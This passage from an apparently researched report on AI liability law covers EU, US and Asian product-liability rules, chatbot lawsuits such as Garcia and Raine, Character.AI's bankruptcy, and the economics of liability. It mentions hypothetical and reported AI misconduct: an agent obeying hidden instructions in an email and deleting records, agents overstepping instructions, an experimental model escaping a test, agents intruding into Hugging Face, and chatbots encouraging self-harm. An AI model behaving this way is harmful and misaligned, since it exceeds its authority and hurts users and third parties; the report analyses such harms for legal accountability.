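This problem is worse when there are several possible causes. Suppose the evidence shows a 40 percent chance that the model caused the harm, a 35 percent chance that the software company caused it by giving the agent too much access, and a 25 percent chance that the receptionist's wording caused it. American civil courts usually require a probability above 50 percent, so the practice would lose against both companies, even though there is a 75 percent chance that one of them was responsible.

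Real cases are often less clear-cut because causes combine. A reckless model can delete a backup only if someone has given it access, and a court can hold both companies liable when it does. Courts have also occasionally shifted the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, and the California Supreme Court made each prove that the injury came from the other's gun. But the plaintiff had already proved that both hunters were careless, and the dental practice can't prove that both companies were.

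Now suppose the deletion began with an email in which an attacker had hidden instructions for the agent. Both companies would blame the attacker, who probably could not be found. The practice would have to show that a properly designed agent would have ignored the email. It seems fair to expect that of an office agent. A defect is much harder to find when a model does its normal job for someone with bad intentions, as when the coding assistant helped a criminal break into a hospital, because writing code is the product's purpose.

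### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has tried to solve several of these problems with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026, a date that a correction made one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An agent on the market before then stays under the old rules unless a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it a new product.

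The dental practice could not claim under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. Even a dentist who owned the practice personally would get no compensation for the records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data also has some private use.

A patient could have a claim, though, if the deleted files recorded a penicillin allergy, the dentist prescribed penicillin before anyone had rebuilt them, and the patient became seriously ill. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction of private data and damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes.

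#### Software as a product

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, and on that basis the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, under the old law, that a newspaper column was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

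The law is less clear when a chatbot gives the same advice. The chatbot is probably best treated as the product and a tendency to give dangerous advice as a defect in it, since a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A company could still argue that the user was harmed by information rather than by a product.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

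#### Who can be sued

The patient can sue the software company, and also the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Each is liable for the whole loss, and they can dispute between themselves who should bear it. A company is also liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on someone else's agent, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

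If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Distributors are liable only if they fail to identify one of these companies, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked. A contract cannot take away the patient's rights.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. This power to obtain evidence is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where each side can already demand the other's documents. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who wanted the developer's test results would be wise to sue the developer as well.

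The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
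| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that an employee deleted the files.

Deleting everything when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. The link between the deletion and the illness is harder to prove, because courts are supposed to judge what damage is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are hardly any. The patient might therefore need the last presumption, which is the most useful one in AI cases. To use it, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or establish that the claim is too difficult to prove. But the directive does not say how probable something must be to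 count as "likely", and judges in different countries may well set different thresholds.

Under the directive, if the agent was defective because it obeyed hidden instructions in emails, neither the attacker's part in the deletion nor the dentist's failure to ask about allergies reduces what the companies owe the patient. A court can reduce the award if the patient was also at fault, perhaps by denying having any allergies.

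#### Later defects and unknown defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If the software company moved its agent to a new model in March and the deletions began in April, it could not avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe in January. A developer whose model weights people run on their own computers can more plausibly argue that it no longer has control.

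The other important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. It includes knowledge that emerges after launch, while the manufacturer still controls the product. Researchers have warned for years that agents overstep their instructions and obey hidden commands, so the defence would be unlikely to cover either problem. It would be more likely to cover a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal.

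#### Losses outside the directive

A person cannot claim under the directive for a privacy breach, discrimination or purely financial loss alone. Excluding financial loss leaves a large gap for software that can spend its users' money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves clients to bear its agent's losses.

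The directive also does not cover a model that its developer never put on the market or into service in the EU, so it would be little help to someone hurt by an experimental model that escaped from a test in California.

### Late and uneven national laws

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

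Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden's law is proposed to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on November 12, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

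Delay in implementing a directive matters because the directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to hope that judges could interpret the old law to match the directive, or sue the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive aims for uniform rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others keep it. Denmark would let courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland would limit orders to existing evidence and would not back them with fines. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier to claim that proof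 is too difficult, which the directive may not allow.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have made causation easier to prove. A claimant would have had to prove that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the company's fault had led to the output, if this was reasonably likely.

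Unlike the product directive, it would have covered companies and any loss that national law compensates, so the dental practice could have used it. But it would have helped only modestly. An office agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the practice would have got the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The practice would still have had to prove that someone was careless.

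The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement on the text. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari defended the decision, arguing that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

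This argument is weak on compensation, because a fine under the AI Act would not pay for anyone's lost records. A better case for withdrawal is that the product directive already covers the most serious harms and that firms can protect themselves by contract. But a small practice has little power to negotiate with a software company, and a person unlawfully rejected by a hiring system has no contract with its developer.

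Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. The comparison is a good argument for treating AI as a product, which the EU already does. Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development, where there is a real gap. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a similar idea after the Hugging Face attack, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

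Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, also wants clearer rules on who is responsible when several companies contribute to an AI system (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Such rules would help claimants like the dental practice more than a presumption that applies only after they have identified the careless company.

### China, Japan and South Korea

Japan, South Korea and China also make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but they define a product more narrowly than the EU now does. Japanese law covers only movable goods, so it covers software inside a robot but not an agent that runs in the cloud. South Korea uses a similar definition. Chinese law is less clear, though in a case about a chatbot's false information, a Hangzhou court treated generative AI as a service and required proof of fault.

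South Korea's product liability law makes proof easier for the products it covers. The court presumes both defect and causation if the claimant shows that the harm occurred in normal use, that its cause lay in an area the manufacturer controlled, and that such harm would not ordinarily happen without a defect. Damages can reach three times the loss if a manufacturer knew of a defect, did nothing, and someone suffered serious physical harm. A patient injured by a surgical robot could benefit from these rules, but the dental practice would most likely have to prove negligence.

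### American law

In the United States, these claims depend mostly on each state's tort law, the judge-made and statutory rules on compensation for harm. American law has no single answer on whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods but includes other things that are distributed and used in much the same way.

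Courts have been more reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell ill and needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. Claimants therefore have a stronger case when they challenge an AI system's design rather than its words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed design claims against a chatbot company to proceed. A claim over an AI agent that deletes files would also suit this approach.

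The practice's bigger problem is that most states do not allow a claim in negligence or product liability for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without an injury or damage to other property. American courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If it doesn't count, the practice has to rely on its contract, and software contracts often limit what the seller owes. If the limit were one year's fees, the practice could recover at most $3,600 of a $100,000 loss.

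If an attacker caused the deletion, the companies would argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. That argument usually fails when the crime was foreseeable and guarding against it was part of the defendant's duty. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame the practice's own mistakes.

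#### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped create or develop.

A chatbot usually composes its own answers, so the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating them. Two of Section 230's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Developers have a better argument for protection when a chatbot repeats a passage from someone else's website. Section 230 is irrelevant to the deleted records, because the practice is not complaining about anything the agent published.

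Companies also invoke the constitutional right to free speech, arguing that a chatbot's answers are protected expression or that users have a right to receive them. Claimants reply that a model has no views to express and that they are suing over a dangerous design. The defence could be a serious obstacle in a case about harmful advice, since American courts have long been unwilling to hold publishers liable for dangerous ideas. It seems weaker when the harm comes from an action such as deleting a folder, which is not speech in any ordinary sense.

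### The state frontier laws and the bills in Congress

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 give injured people no private right of action, so someone hurt after a developer breaks its safety framework cannot sue under these laws. In California, employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, lists liability among the things California gave up to pass SB 53.

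The laws may still help claimants indirectly. If a developer has published a promise to test a model for some danger, a claimant can use the promise as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do, and any failure to keep it as evidence of carelessness. This helps mainly with catastrophic risks, because those are what the frameworks cover, and would do little for a claimant such as a dental practice.

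Several proposals would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Whether an AI agent counts as a product now depends on the state, and the bill would settle that question. The claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the system.

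In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft law, also meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. Its chances have since improved because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

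Other bills would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield them from lawsuits over mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. In return, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its known limits. The shield would not cover recklessness or fraud. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury cases if an approved private body had certified their systems.

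The argument for the RISE Act is that a professional can check the tool's work and already carries insurance. This is reasonable when a dentist who uses AI to read an X-ray can look at the same image. It is much less convincing when the tool's mistakes are hard to see, because the patient could sue only the dentist, who may have been as careful as possible.

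## What lawsuits over AI harms have produced so far

Most private lawsuits over injuries from AI have settled or are still pending. By early December 2026, no jury appeared to have found a chatbot developer liable for a death or injury. But courts have decided some smaller claims about chatbots and one large claim about a car's driving software.

| Case | Stage reached | Result | Legal question |
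|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | Motion to dismiss, May 2025 | Most claims could proceed; later settled | Can a chatbot app be a product, and is its output protected speech? |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | No reported ruling on liability | Undecided | Did ChatGPT's design cause a suicide? |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Judgment without a trial, May 2025 | OpenAI won | Is a chatbot's false statement about someone defamation? |
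| *Benavides v. Tesla*, Florida | Jury verdict, August 2025 | Tesla liable | Does a driver's carelessness excuse the maker of driving software? |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada | Final decision, February 2024 | Airline liable | Is a company responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice? |
| Hangzhou chatbot case, China | Final judgment | Developer won | Is a developer liable for false answers without fault? |

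All of these decisions come from trial courts or, in the Canadian case, a small-claims tribunal. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew Sewell into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the summary of her complaint in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Garcia (2025) also testified to the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged.

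The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including those for negligence, wrongful death and defective design. She also kept Google in the case, partly because the complaint accused it of supplying a component of the product.

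Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but did not extend this treatment to the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to apply at trial. If a chatbot encourages a child to keep talking, a lawyer can describe this as either a design feature or a message.

Character.AI also raised a free-speech defence. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The company could have raised the defence again once there was more evidence. It had not relied on Section 230, so the ruling did not address that defence.

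The decision therefore let Garcia try to prove her case, without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

This case will not produce an answer because it settled. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, with no admission of liability in the court filings. The law firm Wisner Baum counts five cases, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and says the terms are confidential. The Colorado families had signed agreements by July but still needed a judge's approval because the claimants were minors, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Jones reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October after the settlement.

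A settlement guarantees a grieving family payment and spares them a trial they might lose. But settling also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products and speech, and other claimants did not learn what such a case is worth.

Some claims go to arbitration, a private process without a jury, instead of public court. Another mother, testifying as Doe (2025), told the Senate that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract also capped the company's liability at $100.

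### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a note. The Raines' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could accept that figure and still find the product defective if ChatGPT also gave dangerous help in the same conversations. But the figure makes causation harder to prove, as does any evidence that a user was already suicidal.

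Many similar suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California courts before adding four more on October 14, 2026. Many of the earlier cases are now in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles the preliminary questions for all of them. One ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect many families, although each would still have to prove what caused its loss.

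One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* gives his father's account of how ChatGPT's talk of "flourishing" persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The word and its Greek equivalent came up 32 times in three sessions, but a jury would need the surrounding conversation to judge whether ChatGPT introduced the idea or followed Mathias's lead.

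Some claims involve adults. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a different kind of case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If the logs show that she followed a specific dangerous schedule, causation may be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, where the harm built up over many conversations.

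### The cases that courts have decided

*Walters* was the first major defamation case against a chatbot developer to reach judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reader who had seen the company's warnings and checked the claim would not have taken it as fact, and partly because Walters had suffered no loss. OpenAI might do less well in a case where a reader believed a false statement and fired someone because of it.

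A Canadian tribunal found Air Canada negligent for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to a funeral and apply for a discount afterwards, but the airline then refused the discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did find liability, but against a deployer, for a small financial loss and on a question that was not very hard.

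In the Hangzhou case, a user sued a developer for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400) after its chatbot gave wrong information about a university and promised to pay compensation if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise did not bind the developer, that the developer had taken reasonable care, and that the user had not proved a loss. The case supports a fault requirement for ordinary wrong answers, but the court did not have to consider a serious injury.

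*Benavides* is the best evidence of how an American jury might decide a case over AI harm. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the road. The jury assigned the driver 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

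The comparison with chatbots is limited because nobody doubts that a car is a product, and the case involved no free-speech defence. But the verdict shows that a jury can blame a software maker even when it thinks the user was mostly at fault. That matters for OpenAI, whose defence in *Raine* relies partly on Adam's own actions.

### What the suits brought to light

The chatbot lawsuits have revealed more about how chatbots talk with users than about the companies that make them. Most of the new evidence comes from chat logs on users' devices, which families could publish without a court order. The logs show how a model behaves over weeks of conversation with a vulnerable person, which short safety tests can easily miss.

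The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that nobody intervened. If the figures are right, the system detected the danger, but OpenAI had not designed it to respond adequately. An amended complaint argues that the company relaxed its instructions on suicide before Adam's death. It bases this on successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models, so anyone could have found this design decision by reading them.

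OpenAI disclosed some of the most useful facts. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later, it estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI released this estimate without a court order. The estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helped or harmed these users.

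Garcia's lawyers may have obtained internal documents from Character.AI and Google, but few seem to be public. A trial would probably have revealed more. In the Tesla case, the claimants' expert recovered crash data that the company had said it could not find, and the jury saw it.

### Which product changes followed

Both companies made large changes after families sued, but they were under pressure from several directions at once.

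| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces protections for minors on the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental tools |
| August to early September 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about children's safety; the Raines sue a day later | OpenAI announces parental controls |
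| Mid to late September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches the controls and announces a system to estimate users' ages |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

The evidence that lawsuits led companies to add safety features is strongest for 2024, when Character.AI faced much less political pressure and acted within hours or days of each complaint. Even then, the company may already have been working on the features and brought the announcement forward. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, too soon to have begun work on them only after the suit.

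The lawsuits deserve less credit for the under-18 restriction. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes Character.AI calling its steps "more conservative than our peers". In explaining the restriction at the time, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation is only weak evidence, because a company being sued has good reason not to say that the lawsuit changed its product.

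Meta's conduct suggests that a company may change its chatbots without being sued. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and within weeks the company restricted what the chatbots could discuss with teenagers. Meta seems to have faced no comparable suit over a death at the time. But the effects of lawsuits, press coverage and Senate testimony are hard to separate, because the parents who testified were also claimants, and many reporters learned of the deaths from their legal complaints.

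The suits probably led companies to make changes sooner, and to make them stricter, than they otherwise would have. It is unclear whether the changes protect children. For example, a teenager can give a false age, and OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts.

### Why Character.AI went up for sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company has more than $50 million in debts.

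Character.AI said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. These figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, as first reported by 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

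The suits may also have hurt the company by contributing to the restriction on teenagers. Only about a tenth of its American accounts were registered to minors, but some of those minors may have been among its heaviest users, and other minors had probably registered as adults.

### What the sale means for people with claims

The bankruptcy filing automatically paused most private lawsuits against Character.AI. A person with a claim now generally has to file it with the bankruptcy court by a deadline and wait for a share of whatever money is left. The bankruptcy judge cannot set the payout value of an injury or death claim without the parties' consent, so a disputed claim may still need a trial in another court.

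The company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the app without responsibility for earlier injuries, and people with claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. This usually raises the price, which helps creditors as a group, but it means claimants can't be paid from any future earnings of the business.

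Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company, won the auction for the Character.ai app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at more than $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Together, the two bids would bring in about $44.7 million in cash.

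Bankruptcy costs and lenders with security over the assets normally come first. Suppose $20 million then remains and the other creditors, including injured users, are owed $80 million. Each would get 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million. Families that had already received their settlements from Character.AI are in a much better position. If the company had not paid its share of the Colorado settlements before October 12, the families in those cases may have to join the other creditors.

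Google is solvent and could pay damages. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology and brought the founders back to Google. Judge Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case may therefore help future claimants more than the ruling on speech. They would still have to prove that Google was responsible, which no court has decided.

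People who do not yet know they have a claim are the most exposed. In 2009, the new General Motors bought the old company's assets free of claims. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York still let some drivers sue the new company over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the problem and had not given them proper notice of the sale. A former Character.AI user might make a similar argument, but a Delaware court would not have to follow that decision.

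### The states' objection

The attorneys general objected mainly to the sale of private conversations. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) counts more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the data for sale included users' internet addresses, the risk scores Character.AI had given some users, and chats about self-harm with "therapist" characters.

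The 42 attorneys general complained that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with this data or require it to honour deletion requests. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the contract did not name its owners. The company later identified its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Character.AI now says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. It also denies that it is selling to a data broker, arguing that the buyer will keep running the app and existing users will want their chat histories. Excluding minors' data meets the most serious part of the objection, but adults would still have to rely on the buyer's promise to maintain high privacy standards. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

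Jones wants the court to go further and examine the models. Deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model learned from them, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Destroying the models would be a strong remedy for a privacy violation, but it could also eliminate much of what the buyer is paying for, leaving less money for injured users.

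The conversations are also evidence, which parents will need if they later discover that their child was harmed. A bankrupt company with no business left may not preserve them reliably, so the court could have an independent custodian hold the minors' data for litigation without letting the buyer use it.

### Harms that the cases have not tested

Most chatbot suits allege that the product directly harmed its user. The law is much less tested when the user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced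 his paranoid delusions.

Both suits are about encouragement or a failure to intervene. A court could learn little from either about a case in which a model gives a criminal technical skill, such as the ability to shut down a hospital's network or make a pathogen. The claimant in such a case would have to show that the criminal could not easily have got the same help elsewhere, and nobody seems to have had to prove this about an AI model in court.

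Liability for harm by autonomous agents has been tested even less in court. The attack on Hugging Face was a real intrusion with an identifiable victim, but the state of California brought the main lawsuit over it. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit against OpenAI also includes a count about testing autonomous agents. A state can win a penalty or a court order without proving the loss that a private claimant would have to prove, so even a victory for California would not settle what OpenAI owes an organisation whose systems its agents entered.

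Courts also have little experience with AI harm spread thinly over many people. If a faulty agent cost 10 million users $5 each, the total loss would be $50 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $5. The usual solution is a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone affected. The closest example is a proposed class action that a mother and two children filed against OpenAI in October 2026 over its collection of children's data. Class actions would be harder to use for psychological injuries, because each person's history and conversations are different. Many companies' terms also require users to bring claims one at a time in arbitration.

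## How liability changes developers' incentives, alone and with the other duties

Liability gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent harm when courts would make them pay more and when they have the money to pay.

### Care and activity

A judge using Learned Hand's formula decides whether one missing precaution was worth its cost, but a developer has to decide how many precautions to take. Under the economic rule, the developer keeps adding precautions as long as each one costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a company is about to launch a coding assistant and can choose among four levels of care.

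| Level of care | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| Thorough | $30 million | $25 million | $55 million |
| Maximum | $70 million | $10 million | $80 million |

Moving from basic to thorough care costs $20 million and prevents $35 million of harm, so it is worthwhile. Maximum care costs another $40 million but prevents only another $15 million of harm.

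Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the whole total in the right-hand column and chooses thorough care, where the total is lowest. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If courts require thorough care, the company again chooses it, because it would spend $30 million and owe nothing for the remaining harm, while basic care would cost it $70 million.

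The choice between the two rules affects whether the company launches the product at all. Shavell (1980) made this difference central to the economics of accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Launching costs the company $55 million under strict liability but $30 million under negligence. If it expects to earn $40 million before these costs, it launches only under negligence. Strict liability is better here because the assistant costs society more than it earns.

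But a company's earnings can understate what its product is worth. Suppose the assistant also brings $30 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, for example by helping volunteers fix security flaws in free software. The total benefit is then $70 million, and strict liability keeps a worthwhile product off the market. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly for this reason, arguing that general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them. Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might also train its model to refuse many harmless questions.

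Supporters of strict liability, including Shavell, would have governments subsidise the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine question, because the developer would receive it either way and still pay for any harm. This is a good reply when people misuse accurate information, but it matters much less when a model invents a dangerous dose, because the invented answer has no benefit to protect. For clear malfunctions like that, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness without further proof, which would bring negligence closer to strict liability.

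### Harm too large to pay for

In the example, both rules led to the right level of care because courts knew what that level was, victims sued, and the company could pay. But companies often could not pay for catastrophic harm.

Suppose a $20 million precaution would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. It lowers the probability by 0.0005, so the expected harm falls by:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

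The precaution is well worth taking. But if the company can pay only $10 billion, it loses the same amount whether the harm is $10 billion or $100 billion, and the precaution saves it only 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million. That is less than the precaution's $20 million cost, so the company skips it. The company would take the precaution only if it had more than $40 billion at stake, because 0.0005 × $40 billion is $20 million. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award.

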